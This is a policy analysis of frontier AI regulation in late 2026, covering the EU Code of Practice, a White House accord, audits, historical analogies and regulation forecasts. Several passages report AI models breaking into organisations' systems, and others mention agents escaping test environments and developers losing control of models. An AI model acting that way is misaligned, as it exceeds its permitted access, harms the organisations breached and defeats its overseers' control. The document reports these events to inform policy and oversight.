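| Latest date | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 19 April | Settle its safety framework |
| 26 April | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy, if it settled the framework on the 19th |
| 3 May | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 24 May | Deliver the full report, if the AI Office trusts the company enough to accept an interim one first |
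| 3 November | Update the report, if the model has changed and is still among the company's most capable |

The AI Office may first see the risk assessment on the day the model is released to customers, so it may have no chance to review the assessment before release. The developer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them.

Suppose the developer skipped the assessment. Failing to assess systemic risks breaches Article 55 of the AI Act, although breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. The AI Office could demand the documents, and according to Mondaq, its request must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents were inadequate, officials could test the model themselves. The Commission could then fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for skipping an assessment that NIST had recommended,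 but not required, four years earlier.

### What a developer gains by signing the Code

Most of the leading American developers have signed the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission lists 21 companies that accept the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

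Signing the Code simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials focus on whether a signatory adheres to the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers. Signatories also had a grace period until August 2026, during which the Commission promised to treat incomplete compliance as good faith. The Commission must also consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

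Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company has complied if it follows harmonised standards, but not if it follows the Code. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore goes too far in describing the benefit of following the Code as a "presumption of conformity". If a signatory's model caused serious harm, the company could cite the Code in its defence, but the Commission could still find that it had broken the law.

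Much of the Code is vague, for instance where it asks for "appropriate" resources or outside assurance "as appropriate". The Commission has begun to publish guidance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's technology department, DG CNECT, examines who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk and offers a detailed checklist. The Code's preferred arrangement separates the executives who build models from the one who monitors their risks, as other safety-critical industries do. The checklist is not binding, but a company that ignored it would have to explain why its own arrangement was adequate.

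A developer can use one document to satisfy both European and Californian rules. The evaluation group METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a model text that draws mainly on the Code and also on SB 53. If developers adopt such texts, the American public will be able to read details written to meet the Code in the frameworks that California requires developers to publish. California could then also enforce the commitments written for the Code, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow everything in its published framework.

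### Europe's late standards

The Code is meant to be temporary. Developers can rely on it until European standards take effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Commission orders these "harmonised" standards from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Their experts write a draft, and national bodies comment and vote on it. The resulting standard carries the legal presumption only if the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

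In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but the voluntary committees writing them missed the deadline. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the missing standards and guidance made the original date for the high-risk rules, August 2026, unrealistic for many businesses. The EU then postponed those rules, so the committees' lateness in effect delayed the law.

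The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the Commission's request, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management for high-risk systems, so following it does not give frontier developers a presumption of conformity with the systemic-risk obligations. They will probably depend on the Code for several more years.

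The public also finds it hard to see who shapes these standards. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters here because the legal presumption gives private committees some of the influence of a legislature. Unlike large companies, most charities and universities cannot afford to send experts to years of meetings.

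### NIST, ISO and Chinese standards

NIST's framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. In practice, an organisation makes someone responsible, works out how a system could cause harm, tests for that harm and decides what to do about it. A supplement from July 2024 applies the framework to generative AI and lists 12 risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons. Neither document sets a limit that a model must not exceed.

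CAISI's newer guidance is closer to what frontier developers do. Its draft on dual-use models, last revised in January 2025, recommends that developers predict, before building a model, how people might misuse it, and that they manage the risk of weight theft. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, and the next month it started work on standards for AI agents. The agent work looks the most urgent after the summer's break-ins.

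Political leaders can also direct a government agency that writes standards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. Laws that refer to the latest version of a NIST document automatically incorporate such changes.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Unlike NIST's framework, it offers certification. An accredited firm reads the company's policies, checks that staff follow them, returns every year and repeats the full audit after three years. The certificate covers the company's management system, not the safety of any model, and a company with a sound system for managing risks can still misjudge one. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified, and eighteen months later it disclosed that its models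 had broken into three organisations' systems.

China's national standard for labelling AI-generated content is compulsory. Its standard on the security of generative AI services is formally only recommended, but a company that wants approval for a public chatbot has little choice about following it, since it describes what the security assessment should cover. The state has so far issued guidance on frontier risks such as loss of control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. The commitments include adversarial testing and dedicated safety teams.

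### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* lists the company signatories: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

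| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
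| Board committee | Receive reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer goes further than the American state laws because it covers models during training and would apply to a break-in even if nobody was hurt. The state laws would often not require a report in that case. The companies had clearly learned from the summer's incidents.

The accord is weaker on everything that would let outsiders check it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two clean reports might mean very different things. The four layers include no duty to publish an auditor's findings. The December dates are also in an odd order, because companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards have to exist. An auditor could use January to prepare, but could hardly assess compliance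 before the standards were written.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke its promise might still face legal consequences, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Either case would be easier to win against a company that had hired no auditor than against one that had hired a lenient auditor.

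The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that this stops short of supporting a law now. The law firm also sees an antitrust risk in the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards together. Plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute could remove that risk by specifying what competitors may agree on.

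The accord's only known results so far are a meeting and a list of dates. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Their report should arrive around the beginning of February 2027, just after the accord's last deadline.

### Whether developers kept earlier promises

The accord has a precedent in the eight voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from 15 companies in 2023, on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored each of the 16 companies on its public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

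OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure only what companies disclose. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves, so the security score probably understates what companies do. Several of the 16 companies also did not train frontier models. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they cannot check, so low scores are a fair criticism of commitments whose stated purpose included public trust.

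The Seoul commitments of 2024 produced a clearer result because they had a deadline. Twenty companies eventually promised to publish a safety framework, and the first to sign had until February 2025. By the end of that year, 12 had published one, including all five leading American developers. Most of the major companies kept the promise, though some were late, and California law then made publishing a framework compulsory for large developers.

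Companies have also disputed what a promise covers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said the March version had been experimental. Developers can make this argument about almost any promise tied to a "release", but the accord's references to "training and deployment" make it harder to use.

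### How an outside audit works

An audit compares what a company does with a set of criteria. An auditor of a frontier developer would normally agree on the scope, read internal documents, interview staff, examine a sample of decisions and perhaps repeat some of the safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that outsiders can check whether a developer's internal tests measure the intended capability.

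Sampling alone can miss serious failures. Suppose that a developer made 40 decisions to release or update a model in a year and skipped the required assessment in four of them. If the auditor examines ten decisions at random, the chance of picking none of the four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

So the auditor would find no violation in almost a third of such audits. Examining 20 decisions would reduce that share to about 5% but roughly double the cost.

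**Access.** At the lowest level of access, an auditor can only put questions to the model, as a customer does. At an intermediate level, the auditor also gets substantial internal information, and at the highest level, the auditor can study the model's inner workings. More access makes the auditor less likely to miss a danger, but more people then handle valuable secrets that could be stolen. The EU's Code expects extensive access, which according to the Future of Life Institute (2025) can include the model's written reasoning, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, and the version with the fewest safeguards. But a signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

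Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, which rewards leniency. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied the same problem among polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

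The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's risk. Still, none of the experiment's main changes would be hard to copy. A government could collect a fee from each frontier developer and assign the auditor itself. Neither the accord nor Illinois's audit law does this. The market has perhaps five large customers, so an AI auditor has more to fear from losing one than an auditor in Gujarat did.

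### What the company's own framework leaves untested

A developer's framework might commit it to withholding any model that helps more than 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. If the company tests a model with 50 volunteers, eight succeed and it releases the model, an auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, that the result was 16% and that the release followed the rule.

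The audit has not tested whether 20% is a sensible limit, whether the laboratory task resembles making a weapon, or whether 50 volunteers are enough. With eight successes out of 50, the true rate could easily be above 20%, so the sample is too small to be confident that the rate is below the limit. If the framework does not mention agents escaping from a test environment, an auditor who follows it will not look for that.

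Strict audits can even give developers a reason to promise less, because an audit against a vague framework is easier to pass. The EU's Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to assess every year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but the companies do this assessment themselves. An outside auditor needs criteria that the company did not write in order to judge adequacy, so slow work on technical standards limits what audits can achieve.

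Annual audits can also come too late. If a developer releases a model every two months, some models will be out for almost a year before an audit covers them. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as security practices and who reports to whom, but models need to be tested for dangerous capabilities before each release.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California became the first state to regulate who may audit AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits the AI controls needed for compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited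 company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limits as well as its results. The state is due to open the registry in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, which must show the state that it has expertise in AI risks. Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. The incentive is legal protection, which the legislature reduced considerably. The version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) would have made developers immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by their certified models. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

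Replacing full immunity with a weaker incentive was sensible. Full immunity would have made developers eager to buy certificates and certifiers eager to sell them, and victims would have borne the losses when a certificate was issued carelessly. But the weaker incentive may attract few companies.

The legislature's amendments of 24 August also removed a state standards commission and a plan for minimum safety standards, which would have given auditors firm criteria. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the amendments but still called the verification scheme premature. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, working groups remain and will help to identify suitable standards.

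Governor Gavin Newsom seems to want to go further than the laws he signed. Nine days after signing them, he ordered officials to speed them up and to recommend by 16 November whether verification organisations should work on site at frontier developers. He also asked whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models and require reports whenever a developer loses control of one. On-site verifiers could watch a model during training, when an annual auditor would normally be absent. They would also need protection from the company they worked beside every day, ideally including a salary paid by someone else.

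## Past technologies and forecasts

Governments used most of these instruments on earlier technologies, so there is some evidence of how long they leave a powerful invention alone. Four American cases are especially useful for comparison with AI.

| Technology | From first use to binding rule | Trigger | Main instrument | Biggest difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | About a year (1945 to 1946) | The atomic bombings of Japan | State ownership | The government had built the technology itself |
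| Medicines | More than a century, until the first broad federal law in 1906 | Mislabelled remedies, then two drug disasters | Labels, later safety evidence, later approval | A drug stays the same after approval |
| Commercial internet | About a year (1995 to 1996) | Pornography within children's reach | Self-regulation and a few narrow laws | Few people foresaw physical danger |
| Strong encryption | None, because export rules already covered it | Fear of losing intelligence | Export licences | Anyone could run it on an ordinary computer |

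### Atomic energy

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress spent most of that time working on drafts. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress rejected an Army-backed bill for giving the military too much power.

The final text, reproduced in *The McMahon Act* (National Academies Press), required anyone who owned plutonium or uranium 235 to hand it over to a new Atomic Energy Commission. Even transferring uranium ore after mining required a licence. The Commission could distribute material to researchers and recall it from anyone who ignored its safety standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962* calls the result a "virtual Government monopoly".

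The government could move this fast partly because it had paid for the bomb and had few private owners to fight. It also had something physical to control. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) found that nuclear controls focused on things officials could track, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing trained model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

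### Medicines

American drug law took 56 years to move from requiring honest labels to requiring permission before sale. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act banned mislabelled medicines and made manufacturers disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol and opium, but it did not require anyone to test a drug.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. A reform bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It became law in June 1938, about nine months after the first deaths, and required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. They could then start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

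That deadline nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the application in 1960, kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the review period. The drug caused severe physical abnormalities in over 10,000 babies, mostly in other countries, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). In 1962 Congress required evidence that a drug works and made companies wait for explicit approval.

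American state laws on frontier AI resemble the 1906 drug law because they mainly require disclosure. The proposed American AI Security Act resembles the 1938 law because a developer could release its model if officials missed their deadline. But a drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated purpose, whereas developers keep changing their models and customers keep finding new uses for them. A dangerous model can also harm people who never chose to use it.

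### The internet and encryption

The commercial internet is the usual example of successful regulatory restraint. The US government funded the early networks and privatised the main one in 1995. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) credits much of the internet's growth to the policy that followed, which encouraged self-regulation and avoided burdensome rules and taxes. Engineers set the technical standards and once refused a government request to make communications easier to intercept.

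Even so, the government always had some role in the early internet. In February 1996 Congress made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, and in 1998 it passed a law protecting children's data. Officials also kept some control through the physical equipment that carries internet traffic. The early internet posed no obvious threat to human safety, as Vermeer points out, while people have worried about AI's dangers from the beginning.

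With encryption, the rules came before the commercial technology. In 1976, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which let strangers communicate securely, the US government already controlled exports of encryption as munitions. For two decades companies could generally sell only weakened products abroad, unless they let officials obtain the keys. A 1996 report from the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and by 2000 most of the restrictions were gone.

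Vermeer treats the US export controls on encryption as a warning. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still got it and American companies lost sales. Engineers had also built the weak "export-grade" option into common standards, where it was still causing security holes in 2015.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that the default controls for AI might resemble those for cryptography, since both are algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware. The 2026 order against Anthropic did rely on export law. But training a frontier model requires scarce chips, and its developer can keep the weights secret. Cryptography is therefore a better guide to models with published weights than to closed ones.

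### What four cases can prove

The cases show that a government can take over a technology within a year, tighten a weak law after a disaster, or abandon a control that costs too much, but not how often any of this happens.

People tend to remember technologies that became important or caused a political fight. Vermeer chose his cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy them for AI. Even if the four in the table were a random sample, they would prove little. If only 47% of powerful technologies ever got binding rules, four random cases would still all have them about 5% of the time:

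0.47^4 ≈ 0.05.

Whether the US government left early genetic engineering unregulated depends on whether regulation requires a statute or can include funding conditions. In the 1970s, scientists who could combine DNA from different organisms voluntarily stopped their riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on how to resume them. Congress considered legislation on this research but never passed it. The government instead issued guidelines that bound laboratories receiving federal money.

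It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if Congress had left atomic energy to private companies in 1946. Hatz nevertheless argues that a poor analogy can be useful, because people can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

AI regulation has not been slow by these standards. President Biden's order imposed reporting requirements on developers 11 months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, slightly less time than Congress took to legislate on atomic energy. The order lasted less than 15 months.

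### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI regulation differ partly because they use different definitions of regulation. The forecasting platform Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates. Manifold (with play money) and Kalshi (with real money) run markets in which a contract pays out if an event happens. A price of 32 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a chance of roughly 32%.

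In late July 2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance of a new federal safety requirement that year, based on 820 forecasters. Manifold's market on the same question includes the resolution criteria. In June, Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* gave a 35% chance of binding rules on models similar to Mythos 5. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reports Kalshi's price in March, and Kalshi publishes detailed payout rules. All three questions close at the end of 2026.

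| Forecast | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 21% | A federal law or executive order requiring private companies to take safety measures, such as risk assessments or incident reports, because of a model's general capabilities | Rules on particular uses, privacy, copyright or federal purchasing |
| Manifold, 35% | A federal law or final agency rule with mandatory requirements, vetting or licensing for Mythos-class models | Executive orders, voluntary frameworks, export orders under existing powers, state laws |
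| Kalshi, 32% | A federal law that bans products using large language models, limits their training, bars certain uses or restricts foreign trade in them | Duties only to disclose information |

A federal copy of California's SB 53 would probably count for Metaculus but not for Kalshi, while the reverse would be true of a ban on chatbots posing as doctors. The letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 counts for none of these questions. Governments could therefore be heavily involved in AI even if the probabilities on these questions are low.

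By early December no federal law was known to have met any of these definitions, and less than four weeks remained.

Forecasts with later deadlines mostly predate Mythos. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). By November they had lowered it to 25%. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed related odds of 49% for a federal licence to develop frontier models by 2028, but only 16% for a regulator modelled on the FDA by the end of 2027. These odds are consistent, since an existing department could issue the licences.

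Expert surveys are of little help in forecasting AI regulation. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, but it asked mainly about future capabilities and risks, not about when governments would legislate.

### How earlier forecasts did

Several older forecasting questions have reached their deadlines. The clearest is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*. For the answer to be yes, a federal law had to take effect through the president's signature or an overridden veto before 1 January 2026. The law had to mention AI explicitly and impose something binding, such as mandatory standards, prohibited uses or an enforcement mechanism. Executive orders, research funding and general technology laws did not count. The final forecast was 1%, and no such law took effect by the deadline.

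Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* asked nearly the same question. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) asked about a stricter measure. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025) asked whether developers would still have to report on large models at the end of 2025. Its criteria, reproduced in Manifold's *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, match the main duties in President Biden's order.

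For Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, a law qualified only if it required safety evaluations or licences that could in principle stop a model from being trained or deployed. Reporting requirements alone were not enough.

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

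| Event, by the end of 2025 | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for training in the US or California (Metaculus, October 2024) | 10% | No | 0.010 |
| Federal AI regulation (Metaculus, January 2025) | 5% | No | 0.003 |
| Federal AI regulation (RAND, final forecast) | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Reporting duties still in place (Metaculus, November 2025) | 15% | No | 0.023 |
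| National safety law in force (Manifold, mid-December 2025) | 34% | No | 0.116 |

Every answer was no, so somebody who knew nothing about AI and always said 0% would have beaten all of these scores, even though most of them look excellent. Recognising in advance the rare case when a law passes is a harder test of forecasters.

The Manifold market had few traders and was unreliable. Two weeks before the deadline, Congress had not passed a law, but traders still put the chance of one passing in time at one in three. They also thought a law was more likely before 2029 (69%) than before 2030 (66%), which is impossible because any law passed before 2029 has also passed before 2030.

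Real-money markets on AI law are small too. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows that 597 people traded $96,465 on Polymarket, another prediction market. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* reports that users of Kalshi and Polymarket staked more than $1.4 billion on the midterms. Even those busy political markets were badly wrong at times in 2026. For example, traders gave a candidate for governor of Wisconsin a 95% chance of winning her primary, and she lost. A few misses don't show that markets are badly calibrated, since there are thousands of contracts and people notice the failures.

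### Will a strong American law pass in early 2027?

Hashim (2026) made the boldest recent prediction in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. On 4 November, the day after the midterms, he wrote that he suspected Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. The bill would set tough safety standards, require testing and approval of the most powerful models, and preempt less state law.

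Hashim gave no probability or exact deadline, and "passes" could mean approval by Congress or a signed law. A fair test would be whether a federal law requiring government approval for the most powerful models has been enacted by 30 April 2027. A weaker law requiring only audits and incident reports would support his view that the election mattered, but not his specific forecast.

He argues that Democrats need only a few Republican senators, that the defeat will make Republicans more willing to oppose President Trump, and that AI companies will resist less because they expect a Democratic president after 2028. He also thinks Trump might sign a bill he would have refused a year earlier, though he admits nothing is certain with Trump.

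Others were less optimistic before the vote. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, in September, senators said none of three AI bills was moving. The day before the election, Lorica (2026) wrote in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that many proposals might struggle to become law but could become tests for candidates in the 2028 Democratic primary. Rushdi and Akengin found that AI bills in Congress usually stall in subcommittee. The election weakens that precedent because the new majority can choose which bills advance.

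The timetable is fast but not absurd. In 1938 Congress passed a stricter drug law about nine months after the first deaths from a 1937 medicine that killed more than 100 people. Nine months after the July 2026 break-ins would be April 2027, but the break-ins are not known to have killed anyone. A bill might well pass the House by then. A signed law requiring models to be approved looks less likely than not, mainly because Trump has spent most of the past year resisting much weaker duties.

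### Why shared causes matter

Someone who wants to know whether a government will stay out of frontier AI altogether has to combine several uncertain events. Suppose it has five instruments available: statutes, testing, export controls, purchasing conditions and public funding. Each has a 50% chance of going unused. If the chances are independent, all five go unused with probability

0.5^5 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

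But the same officials make many of these decisions. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance of a government that is averse to all five instruments, and leaves each unused with probability 0.9. Under any other government the probability is 0.4. Each instrument still has a 50% chance overall of going unused, since

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5.

The chance that all five go unused is now

0.2 × 0.9^5 + 0.8 × 0.4^5 ≈ 0.118 + 0.008 ≈ 0.13.

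This is about four times as high, even though no instrument has become less likely. Almost all of the 13% comes from the averse government. Multiplying separate probabilities therefore underestimates the chance of complete abstention whenever a common cause, such as a president's ideology or an industry's influence, affects every instrument.

In the model, one decision can also reveal a lot about a government. If an observer learns that the government has used export controls, but knows nothing about the other four instruments, the chance that the government is the averse kind falls from 20% to 4%, because 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04.

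These inputs are invented, and the real relationship could be the opposite. A government that dislikes statutes may rely more on export orders because it has no statute to use, as the Trump administration roughly did in June 2026. If governments substitute one instrument for another like this, the chance that all five go unused could be lower than 3%.

### How a government could return to abstention

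An executive order is easy to revoke. President Trump repealed Biden's AI order on the first day of his term, according to Lawfare. A successor, or Trump himself, could end his testing process just as quickly. Statutes last longer. Removing the existing binding rules on frontier developers in the United States would require state legislators to repeal three laws or Congress to preempt them.

**Court defeat.** In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sending indecent material to minors online. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, and the government relaxed its export rules before the case was settled. Disclosure laws are vulnerable too. In 2024 an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could try the same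 argument against California's SB 53, though reporting a safety test is closer to ordinary product disclosure. The Justice Department's task force may also bring a case, and State of AI lists California's law as a possible early target. A government that lost in court would usually still have other ways to regulate AI.

**Non-enforcement.** Officials can ignore a law without repealing it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the delay. A president who signed an AI law reluctantly could do the same, or could leave the responsible office without staff, which would be harder to notice than repeal.

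If a Chinese developer clearly overtook the American ones, it would strengthen the race argument against testing, audits and licences all at once, making complete abstention more likely. But the history of atomic energy suggests that the government might instead promote the industry while still licensing it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by 1954 the Cold War worries that had once led Washington to restrict commercial atomic energy were leading it to promote the industry. *Atomic Energy Acts* adds that Republicans had long wanted private ownership and that scientists and industry had come to support a change. The new law ended the government's monopoly and let companies build reactors, but they still needed a federal licence.
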